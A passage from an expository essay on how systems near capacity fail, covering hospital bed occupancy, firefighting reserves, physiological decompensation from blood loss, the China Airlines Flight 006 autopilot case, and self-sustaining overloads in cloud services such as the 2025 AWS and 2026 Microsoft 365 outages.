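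The managers of the solid hospital matched each operation's expected end to an expected discharge. They created a new nursing post to allocate beds centrally, and senior managers began helping to decide individual transfers. This was a sensible way to use the last few beds, but it meant that one late discharge disrupted a particular operation. Cook and Rasmussen say that going solid makes accidents more likely and harder to foresee, though it does not itself produce them. Meanwhile, the hospital's finances may improve, because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

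### Stretching and the failure point

Woods and John Wreathall (2008) compared an organisation under rising demand to a metal bar under a growing load. Their graph has demand on the vertical axis and how far the organisation stretches to meet it on the horizontal axis. At first the organisation stretches evenly, using the staff, plans and procedures already in place. Past a certain demand, gaps appear, and people fill them with extra work, borrowed resources and improvised methods. Woods and Wreathall call this the extra region. If demand keeps rising and people run out of ways to fill the gaps, the organisation reaches its failure point.

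Kitchen Soap's *Fundamental*, a blog post by the engineer John Allspaw, applies the model to websites. Many sites record every change on one main database and send copies to other machines, which answer readers' requests. Adding machines is a planned response that works well as the number of readers grows. But if changes come too fast, the copies are always out of date, however many there are. Engineers then have to divide the data among several databases, which is a different and much larger job.

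Relying on the extra region can have a serious drawback, as in a children's hospital that MacKinnon and colleagues studied. If an emergency arrives when critical care is full, the nurse who leads the team can stop coordinating and look after the new patient in an improvised bed. This gives the hospital another bed but leaves it without its coordinator when it badly needs one.

The pandemic put hundreds of intensive care units in the extra region at once. Kohler, De Corte and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of intensive care strain on patients' outcomes*, collected data from 280 units in 45 countries on each unit's busiest day in early 2020, and did so again with fewer units in 2021. In 2020, intensive care beds rose to a third above normal, but staffing did not keep up. Patients per nurse rose from 1.9 to 2.3, and about three-quarters of centres brought in nurses without intensive care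 training. Pressure sores were more common where each nurse had more patients, and less common where the hospital had specialist teams to help with procedures. Breathing tubes came out by accident more often in units that relied on nurses from elsewhere. These are correlations from single-day snapshots, and units differ in many other ways, but these complications are what one would expect when beds increase faster than skilled staff.

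The stress-strain model is a weak measuring tool. Stretch has no unit, and nobody can draw a hospital's curve before a surge. A good ward manager also changes what they do when they expect a heavier load tomorrow, which steel does not. The model is more useful for helping managers ask whether the plan is still working or whether staff are keeping things running by improvising, since managers may not be able to see the difference from an office.

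### Calling for help before the need is certain

In their work on urban firefighting, Woods and Branlat discuss a signal for saturation, "all hands," which means that every crew at the scene has a task. The fire may still be under control at that point, but if a floor collapses or a firefighter goes missing, the commander can send help only by taking a crew away from something else. Commanders therefore try to keep a tactical reserve of crews at the scene who are ready but have no task yet.

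How large the reserve should be depends on how fast demand is growing and how long help takes to arrive. If a fire needs one more crew every four minutes and reinforcements take twelve minutes, the commander has to call for them while three crews are still free. If the commander calls only when the last crew has gone in, the fire will be one crew short after four minutes and three short by the time help arrives. The shortfall would probably be larger in practice, because this example assumes that a shortage of crews doesn't make the fire grow faster.

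A commander who calls for extra crews early cannot be certain they will be needed, and sometimes they will have nothing to do. If a fire service treats every such call as a mistake, its commanders will learn to wait. Automatic systems also have a delay between requesting capacity and getting it. An autoscaler that checks demand every 15 seconds, and whose new copies take two minutes to start, needs enough spare capacity to cover more than two minutes of growth in demand.

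### Whether crowded hospitals are brittle

Hospitals have been using up their reserves. MacKinnon and colleagues report that National Health Service beds in England fell from about 299,000 in 1987/88 to 141,000 in 2019/20. Some of this reflects better medicine, since many patients who once stayed for days now go home the same day. *Health Care Staffing Shortages and Potential National Hospital Bed Shortage* reports that occupancy in the United States has settled 11 percentage points above its pre-pandemic level, apparently because staffed beds fell by 16 per cent without a corresponding change in admissions. A hospital can therefore move much closer to saturation without any rise in demand.

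It is less clear whether this makes hospitals brittle. *The implications of intensive care unit capacity strain* (2016) considers whether an intensive care unit is like a balloon, which stretches and then bursts, or like a motor, which has no such breaking point.

The best evidence for the balloon comes from *Stress on the Ward* (2013), which analysed the records of 82,280 patients with six dangerous conditions in 83 German hospitals. It estimated that mortality begins to climb at an occupancy of 92.5 per cent. About 17 per cent of the patients were in hospital on days above that level, and high occupancy accounted for one in seven of the deaths among them. Their mortality was therefore about a sixth higher than it would otherwise have been, which is a great deal of harm but not a collapse.

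HealthDay's *Inpatient Mortality Up With Exposure to High Capacity Utilization* (2023) reports that Basel researchers analysed more than 1.1 million Swiss patients and found that each extra day of high occupancy raised the odds of dying in hospital within 14 days by 2 per cent. *COVID-19-specific Prefectural Hospital Bed Utilization Rate and In-hospital Mortality Among COVID-19 Patients* compared regions of Japan over three years. The odds of death were 1.9 times as high when between half and three-quarters of the beds set aside for COVID-19 were full, and 2.2 times as high when more than three-quarters were full, as when under a quarter were. Most of the increase came long before the beds ran out. It may partly reflect the disease itself, since the worst waves also filled the most beds.

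In *The Impact of Hospital Bed Occupancy on Patient Flow*, Riahi, Boyle and colleagues (2026) looked for occupancy thresholds in 25 public hospitals in Queensland, Australia, over five and a half years. In the larger hospitals, overcrowding grew rapidly once occupancy passed 85 to 90 per cent. In *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*, Linder, Winblad and Isaksson (2026) followed 234,325 emergency admissions to nine Swedish hospitals and recorded when patients were placed in another specialty's ward. The daily chance of this was only about 1.5 times as high in departments above 115 per cent occupancy as in those below 85 per cent.

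An occupancy of 115 per cent is possible because the Swedish figure counts staffed beds, and a department's chief physician generally decides how many patients the staff can reasonably care for. Full occupancy is therefore a judgement about safe workload, which staff can and do exceed. One of the nine hospitals averaged 104 per cent over the whole period. This flexibility may be why the national statistics show mostly gradual harm. They also average over thousands of wards and nights, so a sudden failure in one unit on one night would barely affect them.

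Lowering occupancy seems to help, though the evidence is thin. HospiMedica's *Hospital Bed Occupancy Rate Linked to Death Rate* describes a 2015 study in which a hospital reduced the occupancy of its medical beds from 93.7 to 90.2 per cent, and its mortality measures fell by 4.5 to 4.8 per cent. But the hospital had also introduced daily ward rounds by senior doctors, which could have saved lives on their own.

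### Running full safely

Some systems run at or near capacity for years with little trouble. A full airliner is as safe as one with ten empty seats, because the airline refuses further passengers. A computer that runs overnight calculations can be busy all the time if nobody needs the results before morning. A hospital can move a patient to a neighbouring hospital that has room. *Stress on the Ward* estimated that pooling the capacity of nearby hospitals would have cut deaths from high occupancy by 34 per cent.

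Load shedding is the deliberate refusal of some work so that the rest can be done. Refusing even a small share can greatly reduce delays. The single server at 95 per cent utilisation takes 20 minutes on average to complete a one-minute task. If it refuses new tasks whenever ten are already there, it turns away about 7 per cent of them and completes the others in about 5 minutes on average. This works only if the senders of refused tasks wait a while before trying again. If they retry at once, as computer programs often do, the load hardly falls.

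Sweden's hospital guidelines make a similar distinction. Linder and colleagues report target occupancies of 85 per cent for unplanned care and 95 per cent for planned care. Planned patients arrive on a schedule, and most can wait another week. The claim that systems near saturation are brittle therefore holds for work that arrives unpredictably, cannot wait and cannot be sent elsewhere, such as emergency care and firefighting.

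### How much reserve to pay for

Extra reserve is worth having if the chance of needing it, multiplied by the cost of not having it, is greater than the cost of keeping it. Suppose an extra staffed bed costs £1,000 a day, and not having it on a day when someone needs it costs £20,000 in cancelled operations and harm to patients. The bed is worth paying for if someone would need it on more than one day in twenty. By this rule, the unit that averages 17 patients should have 24 beds and run at 71 per cent occupancy. The hospital that averages 170 patients should have a little over 190 beds and run at 89 per cent. A single national target of 85 per cent would be too high for the unit and too low for the hospital.

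The calculation assumes that patients arrive independently, so it underestimates the reserve needed in a region that has flu epidemics. It also requires someone to put a price on harm that may never appear in the hospital's accounts. In practice, the cost of empty beds appears in the budget every month, while patients bear most of the harm from a shortage.

A reserve can be in use on ordinary days. At the children's hospital that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, emergency admissions average 26 a day but can reach 40, and staff make room by postponing planned operations. This is much cheaper than keeping beds empty for a crisis. However, the children still need their operations, so after a bad winter the backlog can keep the beds full into the spring, much as the wound-up controller keeps the heater running after the weather has turned warm.

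## Decompensation: successful correction that hides a growing problem

A long waiting list at least shows that a hospital is short of beds. Many systems give no such sign, because they keep the quantity people watch at its normal value until their capacity to correct it runs out. This pattern is called decompensation, and it has two phases.

The house with the 5-kilowatt heater goes through both on a night when the temperature outside falls from 10 °C to −4 °C. The load on the heater grows all evening, but the room stays at 20 °C until the heater reaches its limit. Then the room starts to cool. Someone with only a chart of the room temperature would see a flat line and then a drop, and would probably look for a fault that began when the room started to cool.

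The central claim about decompensation is therefore that the most informative signal is how hard the system is working relative to its limit. That limit may be uncertain or change. A hospital that meets its waiting-time target can count its overtime hours, but nobody knows how many more the staff would accept, or for how long.

### Slow decline or collapse

When the heater reaches its limit, the house cools gradually and settles at a lower temperature, because it loses less heat as it cools. This partly makes up for the shortfall in heat, so a small overload does little harm.

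Other processes move further away once something has displaced them. A pencil balanced on its point does this, and so would the X-29 without its control system. A simple equation for such a process is

dx/dt = ax + d − u,

where x is the displacement from where the process should be, d is a steady disturbance and u is the correction, which cannot exceed u_max. The constant a is positive and determines how fast a displacement adds to itself. To hold x at zero, the controller sets u equal to d. If something then knocks the process to a positive x, the most the controller can do is apply u_max. The displacement shrinks only if ax + d − u_max is negative, so recovery is possible only if

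x < (u_max − d)/a.

With a = 1 and u_max = 10, the system can recover from displacements below 8 when the disturbance is 2, but only from those below 1 when the disturbance is 9. Before any knock, x is zero in both cases, while the correction is 2 in the first and 9 in the second. After a knock of 2, full correction brings x back to zero in about 0.3 time units under the smaller disturbance. Under the larger one, x grows despite full correction and has passed 20 after three time units.

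If the disturbance rises to 11, just above the maximum correction, x grows even without a knock, reaching 1.7 after one time unit and 147 after five. If a were −1, making the process self-correcting like the house, the same shortage would let x drift to 1 and stay there. Whether a system sinks slowly or collapses can therefore depend less on the size of the overload than on how the process behaves without correction.

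The share of capacity in use is also an incomplete measure of danger. With a disturbance of 9 and a = 0.1, there is room for a displacement of 10 instead of 1, because the process runs away more slowly. An operator needs to know how fast the process runs away as well as how much correction is left. Slower recovery from small knocks may be another warning sign, though a statistical one.

A collapse can also begin when the correction stops. Suppose the controller switches off while x is zero, and a person must take over and apply full correction before x leaves the recoverable range. If one time unit is ten seconds, the person has 16 seconds when the disturbance is 2 and about one second when it is 9. This is one reason late handovers from automation are dangerous.

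### Simulated bleeding

Physiologists can observe both phases in the laboratory. Mean blood pressure is roughly the flow of blood from the heart multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels. Suppose bleeding halves the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat, from 80 to 40 millilitres. If the heart speeds up from 65 to 104 beats a minute, the flow falls by only a fifth, from 5.2 to about 4.2 litres a minute. If the vessels also narrow enough to raise their resistance by a quarter, the pressure returns to its original level. *Cardiovascular reserve as an integrative physiological construct* (Gabbay, Fein and Drescher, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that blood pressure may stay normal until a patient has lost more than 30 per cent of their blood.

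Researchers cannot ethically bleed volunteers until they collapse, so they simulate blood loss with lower-body negative pressure. The volunteer lies with the legs and hips in a chamber sealed at the waist, and a pump lowers the air pressure inside, which draws blood away from the heart and into the lower body. In *Reproducibility of a continuous ramp lower body negative pressure protocol*, Kay and Rickards (2015) increased the suction by 3 millimetres of mercury a minute until each of 18 healthy people was close to fainting. This took about 27 minutes on average, by which time stroke volume had fallen by 54 per cent. When the volunteers repeated the test at least four weeks later, the average was 28 minutes, and those who had lasted longest the first time tended to do so again.

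The final drop in pressure is often abrupt. When a person is close to fainting, the nervous system may slow the heart and relax the blood vessels, which removes the compensation when the body most needs it.

The body seems to respond to suction in much the same way as it does to bleeding. Gabbay and colleagues describe an experiment on 13 baboons in which researchers removed up to a quarter of each animal's blood and, separately, applied matching levels of suction. An index of the animals' remaining reserve fell in both cases, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.96.

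### Measuring the body's reserve

Victor Convertino of the US Army Institute of Surgical Research has spent more than a decade on a way to measure this reserve. In Uniformed Services University's *New Artificial Intelligence Tool Predicts Hemorrhagic Shock for Injured Warfighters* (2026), Convertino explains that vital signs such as blood pressure are lagging indicators, which reflect the secondary effects of bleeding. The alternative is the compensatory reserve, which *An Explainable Machine-Learning Model for Compensatory Reserve Measurement* defines as

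reserve = 1 − B / B_max,

where B is the blood a patient has lost and B_max is the loss at which that patient would decompensate. Someone who has lost 0.8 litres has a reserve of 60 per cent if their limit is 2 litres, but only 20 per cent if it is 1 litre. The formula has the same form as the one for an actuator's remaining capacity, with load in place of effort.

In a real emergency, nobody knows either number. In the chamber, suction simulates blood loss, and researchers learn each volunteer's limit when the experiment ends. At a suction of 45 millimetres of mercury, a volunteer whose limit is 60 has a quarter of their reserve left, and one whose limit is 90 has half. The Army researchers trained a neural network on recordings from 194 volunteers to estimate the reserve from the shape of the pulse wave, which a finger clip can record.

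Ortiz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evaluation of a real-time implementation of compensatory reserve measurement*, tested the network on 20 volunteers. They increased the suction every five minutes, first in steps of 15 millimetres of mercury up to 60 and then in steps of 10. Average blood pressure held steady or rose slightly over several steps, while the estimated reserve fell throughout. An alarm triggered by a 15-percentage-point drop in the reserve within five minutes went off an average of 18.3 minutes before the end of the experiment. The same kind of alarm gave 6.5 minutes' warning when it used heart rate and 3.7 minutes when it used blood pressure. The central claim predicts this order, because blood pressure is what the body holds steady, heart rate is part of the effort to do so, and the reserve compares the load with the person's own limit.

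The 18 minutes' warning depends heavily on the pace of the experiment. A volunteer who reaches their limit at the end of the 70-millimetre step has spent 25 minutes under suction, and by definition the first step uses 21 per cent of their reserve. An alarm for a 15-point drop should therefore go off within minutes of the start. But a patient whose bleeding takes two hours to exhaust the reserve loses about 4 points every five minutes and might never trigger it. An alarm set at a fixed reserve of 40 per cent would work at any pace, but it gave only 6.6 minutes' warning, about the same as heart rate. The network was also weakest close to the limit. For a typical volunteer, it detected only 60 per cent of the readings in which the true reserve was below 40 per cent.

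Bedolla, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Comparison of Machine Learning-Enabled Devices for Measuring Compensatory Reserve Status*, compared the Army's device with an older one that American regulators accepted in 2016. In 20 volunteers, the average difference between the two was close to zero, but single readings could differ by about 20 points in either direction. Bedolla and colleagues therefore advise medics to follow the trend rather than base a decision on one reading. Since both devices were trained on data from suction experiments, their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate in bleeding patients.

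Results from injured patients are mixed. Gabbay and colleagues compare tests by the chance that a test ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random one who does not, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In a study of 89 patients at one trauma centre, the reserve index scored 0.83 at predicting who would need life-saving treatment for bleeding, and blood pressure scored 0.62. But in a study of 696 patients on their way to hospital, the reserve index scored only 0.65 at identifying severe bleeding, compared with 0.74 for blood pressure and 0.72 for the shock index, which is heart rate divided by blood pressure. The reserve index's advantage over the shock index can be small even in the laboratory, where Convertino and colleagues found scores of 0.95 and 0.91 respectively in 172 volunteers.

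Several things could explain the disappointing result. Laboratory volunteers start healthy and lie still, while a patient in an ambulance moves, which disturbs the pulse wave. The patient may also have already reached the second phase, when blood pressure is informative. And both patient studies used the treatment patients received to determine who had been bleeding badly. Doctors decide whom to treat partly by blood pressure, so such comparisons favor blood pressure.

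The review calls for some caution because Gabbay invented a competing index, although the review reports weak results for that index too. It found no study in which using either measure to guide treatment improved patients' outcomes. The experiments are strong evidence that the body decompensates in two phases, but much weaker evidence that medics with a reserve monitor will save more lives.

### China Airlines Flight 006

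On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the flight from the flight recorder. Nearly ten hours after takeoff, the aircraft was at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. The autopilot was flying, and a linked system controlled the thrust.

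In light turbulence, the system reduced the thrust of all four engines, then increased it again. The outer engine on the right failed to speed up with the others, and about a minute and a half later it stopped producing power. The NTSB attributed this to a worn fuel control and the extra load of supplying air to the cabin. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous few days. Both times the crew had restarted it at a lower altitude and continued safely.

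With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but this autopilot could not move the rudder, so it used only the control surfaces on the wings. As it did so, the captain's control wheel turned to the left. The autopilot could apply at most the equivalent of 22.9° of wheel.

| Time | Wheel turned left | Share of autopilot's limit | Bank angle |
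|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | 0° | 0% | level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 31% | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 87% | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | 100% | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | 100% | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 96% | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 87% | 64° right |

The aircraft stayed almost level for more than two and a half minutes while the autopilot increased its correction from zero to its limit. Just over a minute later, the aircraft had banked 64° to the right.

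The load kept growing after the engine had failed, because the aircraft was slowing down. The force from a control surface varies roughly with the square of the airspeed. Between 10:12:30 and 10:14:50, the speed fell from about 250 to 221 knots, so the same deflection produced over a fifth less force. The correction itself slowed the aircraft further, because using the wing surfaces without the rudder made it fly slightly sideways, which added drag. This is a milder form of the self-sustaining overload that can disable computer services.

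The captain was concentrating on the airspeed. He told the flight engineer to restart the engine, but the attempt failed, as the engine could not be expected to restart above 30,000 feet. At about 10:14:30, he took the autopilot out of altitude hold and used it to lower the nose. The speed kept falling, so at 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster by hand. He had not used the rudder, although his training manual told pilots to trim it until the wheel was roughly centred before disconnecting the autopilot.

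The wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds and then turned up to 59° to the right, the direction the aircraft was already rolling. The 747 rolled upside down and then all the way round, with its nose as much as 68° below the horizon. It fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. It had entered cloud, and the pilots were so disoriented that they thought their attitude indicators, which show the aircraft's orientation relative to the horizon, had failed. The flight engineer thought the other three engines had stopped too. The NTSB concluded that the indicators and those engines had been working throughout.

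Forces of up to about five times gravity bent the wings and broke off large parts of the horizontal tail. At about 11,000 feet the aircraft came out of the cloud, and the captain used the real horizon to regain control. He levelled off at about 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured.

The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". That describes events well up to 10:13:43, but it doesn't explain the last 50 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, when the aircraft had rolled past level and the attitude indicator, right next to the airspeed indicator, was showing a growing bank to the right. Masking had let the problem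 grow, but the captain spent the remaining time fixated on airspeed.

The aircraft also had capacity left when the autopilot reached its limit. According to the training manual, the rudder trim could balance the loss of an outer engine, but nobody used it.

### Cases that test the idea

Almost any failure can easily be described afterwards as having two phases, so the concept of decompensation is useful only if it excludes some failures. It clearly excludes the 1996 crash of a Fokker 100 in São Paulo, which appears in *Automation in Aviation*, a survey of accidents (Gawron, 2019). During take-off, the right engine's thrust reverser, which directs thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, unlocked and deployed. The pilots received a mistaken alert about the autopilot. No correction had been hiding a growing disturbance, so a gauge of the system's effort would have given no warning.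 Reserves still matter in such a case because they determine how large a sudden disturbance the aircraft can survive.

The crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco in 2013 developed more slowly, but it was not decompensation either. The pilot flying had unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control during the approach, so nothing was keeping the speed normal while a hidden problem grew. The airspeed indicator showed the decline, but the crew did not monitor it adequately. The natural remedy is therefore an earlier warning about airspeed, and a display of the automation's effort would add little.

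Flight 006 is a harder test of the central claim because the autopilot's effort was visible. The captain's control wheel was turning in front of him, but he did not have his hands on it, and it was not among the instruments he regularly checked. The information that is most useful, according to the central claim, was available to him and made no difference.

Van den Eijkel (2023), in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, tested how often this happens. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-engine propeller aircraft by hand and on autopilot. In one scenario, simulated ice pushed the nose up while the autopilot moved the control column forward to compensate, until it reached the limit after 92 seconds. Eight of the twenty pilots noticed nothing until then. Of the 13 with their hands on the controls, 11 noticed in time, compared with one of the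 other seven. The pilots chose whether to hold the controls, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely to do so. Still, the difference is large, and feeling the column move is a plausible explanation.

In another scenario, an engine gradually lost power. Pilots took about 20 seconds on average to notice, whether flying by hand or on autopilot. With the autopilot on, most saw the pressure drop on an engine gauge, and none mentioned the control column. Compensation hides only the quantity it controls, so it is most dangerous when that quantity is the main clue to the problem.

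People can also misread the effort when they do see it. Van den Eijkel describes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 near Jakarta, which killed everyone on board. The left engine's thrust fell while the right engine stayed at climb power, and the autopilot turned the wheel to the right to compensate. The correction was not enough, and the aircraft rolled slowly to the left until an alarm warned of the bank angle. The crew apparently concluded from the wheel's position that the aircraft was banking too far to the right, and the pilot steered hard left. A wheel turned to the right can mean that the autopilot is making a right turn or that it is failing to prevent a left one. To warn the pilot, the display would have to distinguish the two and show how much more the autopilot could correct.

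## Overload that sustains itself

The autopilot on Flight 006 reached its limit while pushing the aircraft in the right direction. Other systems react to overload by adding to it. When a web page fails to load, people reload it, so a site that was already overloaded by one request from each visitor now receives two. If enough people do this, the site can stay overloaded long after the original problem has gone.

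*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its trigger is gone. The trigger may be a burst of visitors, a broken machine or a bad software change. The failure continues because of a sustaining effect, a feedback loop in which the system's own reactions to overload keep it overloaded.

The sustaining effect distinguishes metastable failure from decompensation. The house with the undersized heater gets cold on a freezing night but warms up again when the weather turns mild. In a metastable failure, the system stays overloaded even after outside demand eases. A backlog of postponed operations also outlasts its cause, but it shrinks as long as the hospital treats patients faster than new ones arrive. A system in metastable failure creates new work as fast as it clears the old.

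In a blog post about the paper, Brooker (2021), an engineer, welcomes the attention to the problem but says the paper overstates its novelty, since people in control engineering, operations research and health care already knew of such failures. Hospitals may have a loop of this kind, because a patient discharged early from a full intensive care unit may have to be readmitted. This would be a metastable failure only if readmissions kept the unit full after the original surge had ended, which would take a great many of them.

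### A service that stays stuck

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 attempts a second. When it receives more, a queue forms and many requests time out, meaning the user's program stops waiting for the answer. The service still works on these abandoned requests, so it completes only 400 useful ones a second. Users make 800 new requests a second, and their programs retry a failed request up to three times. Normally, the service answers all 800.

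Then a fault stops the service for one second. If each failed attempt returns a second later, the load develops as follows.

| Seconds after the fault began | New requests | Retries | Total attempts | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (service stopped) | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 2 | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 400 |
| Eventually | 800 | about 1,710 | about 2,510 | 400 |

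The last row comes from an equation. Let λ be the number of new requests a second, L the total number of attempts a second, and p the share of attempts that fail. Every request causes one attempt. A share p of requests need a second attempt, p² need a third and p³ need a fourth, so

L = λ(1 + p + p² + p³), with p = 1 − 400/L.

The sum in brackets equals (1 − p⁴)/(1 − p), and 1 − p equals 400/L. Substituting these gives

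λ(1 − p⁴) = 400.

A request is lost only if all four attempts fail, so the left side is the number of requests that eventually succeed each second. When λ is 800, p⁴ is 0.5, p is about 0.84, and L is about 2,510. Half the requests never get an answer, even though the fault is over and the service has the capacity to answer all of them.

The service stays stuck as long as L is above 1,000, which requires p to be above 0.6. Setting p = 0.6 in the last equation gives λ = 400/(1 − 0.6⁴), or about 460. The service therefore recovers only when new requests fall below about 460 a second.

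| New requests per second | Attempts per second while stuck | Requests eventually completed |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2,510 | 50% |
| 600 | 1,670 | 67% |
| 500 | 1,210 | 80% |
| 450 | the service recovers | 100% |

If an operator turns away three in eight users, cutting new requests from 800 to 500, the success rate improves but the service does not recover. Turning away a few more lets it recover fully, and within seconds it can accept all 800 again. An operator who doesn't know about this threshold might easily conclude at 500 that refusing users doesn't work.

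The overload sustains itself only if there are both retries and wasted effort. Without retries, the load would return to 800 requests a second as soon as the fault ended. Without wasted effort, the service would complete 1,000 requests a second even when overloaded, which is more than users ask for, so the retries would soon stop.

Real services seldom drop from 1,000 completions to 400 at a single point, and their engineers may not know either number. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes combining queueing models, simulations and emulated services, which an engineer refines step by step to predict when a service is vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simpler model for predicting whether a system has such stuck states.

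### Why operators run close to the trap

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a general rule for finding a load at which a system is certain to recover once the trigger has gone. The rule divides the system's normal capacity by the largest factor by which the sustaining effect can multiply the load, then by the largest factor by which it can reduce the capacity. In the example, retries can multiply the load by four and wasted effort can cut the capacity by a factor of 2.5, so the safe load is 1,000/(4 × 2.5), or 100 requests a second. At that load, the service would cope even if every request used all four attempts. The rule is cautious, since the example recovers at any load below 460 requests a second, but it needs much less information than the full calculation.

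Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90 per cent of requests, the same database can support 3,000 a second. But if a restart empties the cache, all 3,000 reach the database, which is then so overloaded that its answers arrive too late to refill the cache, and the overload continues. A database that could handle all 3,000 would prevent this, but few businesses would pay for ten times the capacity they normally use. The cache lets the service handle ten times as many requests, but also makes it possible for a restart to disable it. The example shows a trade-off between efficiency and brittleness without relying on any general theorem about adaptive systems.

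Vulnerability varies by degree between certain safety and certain failure. Huang and colleagues show that a system avoids sustained overload if the amplification during the trigger stays smaller than the ratio of normal capacity to normal load. That ratio is 1.25 in the example, which leaves very little time. At a load of 500 it would be 2, and a brief fault might end before the retries had built up. Longer faults are more dangerous because they give the loop more time to grow, so engineers have to fix the trigger before the overload can continue without it.

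### Twenty-two reported failures

Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common such failures are. They identified 21 metastable failures, four each at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and nine at other organisations ranging from IBM and Facebook to much smaller companies and projects. A case from inside Twitter, where some of the researchers worked, brought the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations.

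About 45 per cent of the triggers were either engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configuration changes, or existing software bugs. Around 35 per cent of the incidents involved a sudden rise in load. Nearly half of the incidents had more than one trigger, which makes them hard to anticipate by testing one trigger at a time.

Retries were by far the most common sustaining effect and played a part in more than half of the incidents. Other effects were less obvious. At Spotify, the software wrote extra diagnostic records whenever a request timed out, so failures took more work than successes. At Twitter, engineers ran a peak load test on a busy day. As jobs piled up, they occupied more memory, and the program spent longer on garbage collection, which means finding and freeing memory it no longer needs. This slowed the jobs, so more piled up. The engineers reduced the load three times, and the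 success rate stopped falling, but it stayed below its target until the service restarted.

In over half of the incidents, operators recovered by shedding load. The outages commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

These percentages describe outages that were serious enough for a company to publish a report. The researchers also had to judge from incomplete descriptions whether a sustaining effect was present, and they marked several cases as only plausible. One case does not meet their own definition, because the system recovered by itself when the trigger ended. It was a database cluster running at 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity that had a large overload with many retries, and it illustrates how spare capacity prevents a metastable failure. The study's finding about severity is better supported. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding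 decade were metastable.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A failure in the northern Virginia region of AWS, which rents out computing power to other companies, disrupted services for more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automation that keeps the network address of the DynamoDB database up to date. One program writes plans that list which machines should receive the database's traffic. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, carry out the plans.

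On this occasion, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached the database's main address, another Enactor had already applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other Enactor, which was deleting obsolete plans, then deleted that old plan, leaving the address empty. The inconsistent records blocked any further automatic update. Engineers restored the address by hand at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, just over two and a half hours after the failure began.

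Up to this point, the fault lasted because nothing could correct it. Load did not sustain it, so there was not yet a metastable failure.

The next stage does fit the definition. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual computers, uses a manager program that holds a temporary lease on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes. Renewal depends on the database, so the leases had been expiring since the outage began. When the database came back, the manager tried to renew a very large number of them at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The trigger was gone, but the manager could make no progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

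The engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted some of the machines running the manager, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again. Recovery took about three hours after the database was repaired, longer than the database failure had lasted.

Two later problems are harder to classify. A backlog of network settings delayed new virtual computers until 10:36, but it seems to have been an ordinary backlog that shrank as engineers reduced the load and the system worked through it. The delay also caused the health checks that remove faulty machines from service to alternately fail and pass working machines. This switching overloaded the checking system, which then took more capacity out of use. That looks like a self-sustaining loop, but engineers disabled the automatic removal at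 9:36, while new machines were still getting their settings late, so nobody can tell whether the loop would have continued without the delay.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed for users around the world and took almost 24 hours to recover fully. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) blames a defect in the servers of a network gateway that carries users' traffic to email and other services. The defect, which Microsoft had introduced in July while fixing a different problem, made a server unresponsive under high load. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, which were less susceptible.

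Three ordinary conditions then coincided. Planned maintenance had taken nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity out of service. Teams, the chat and meetings service, had moved its traffic onto this gateway about 15 hours earlier, after a problem elsewhere. It was also the busiest time of day in North America. Microsoft says this combination was within normal limits and would have done no harm without the defect.

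When a server stopped responding, the traffic system sent its users to working servers, which normally protects users from an isolated fault. With 14 per cent of the servers missing, each of the others receives about 16 per cent more traffic, which it can usually absorb. But in this outage the extra load made the defect more likely to disable the next server, whose traffic then moved to the rest. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers were unresponsive. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives this figure for North America. If a fifth of the servers carry all the traffic, each receives five times its usual share.

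The gateway consists of thousands of units that are supposed to fail independently. The isolation between them failed because of what iTnews reports as "a separate issue", which Microsoft's first account did not explain.

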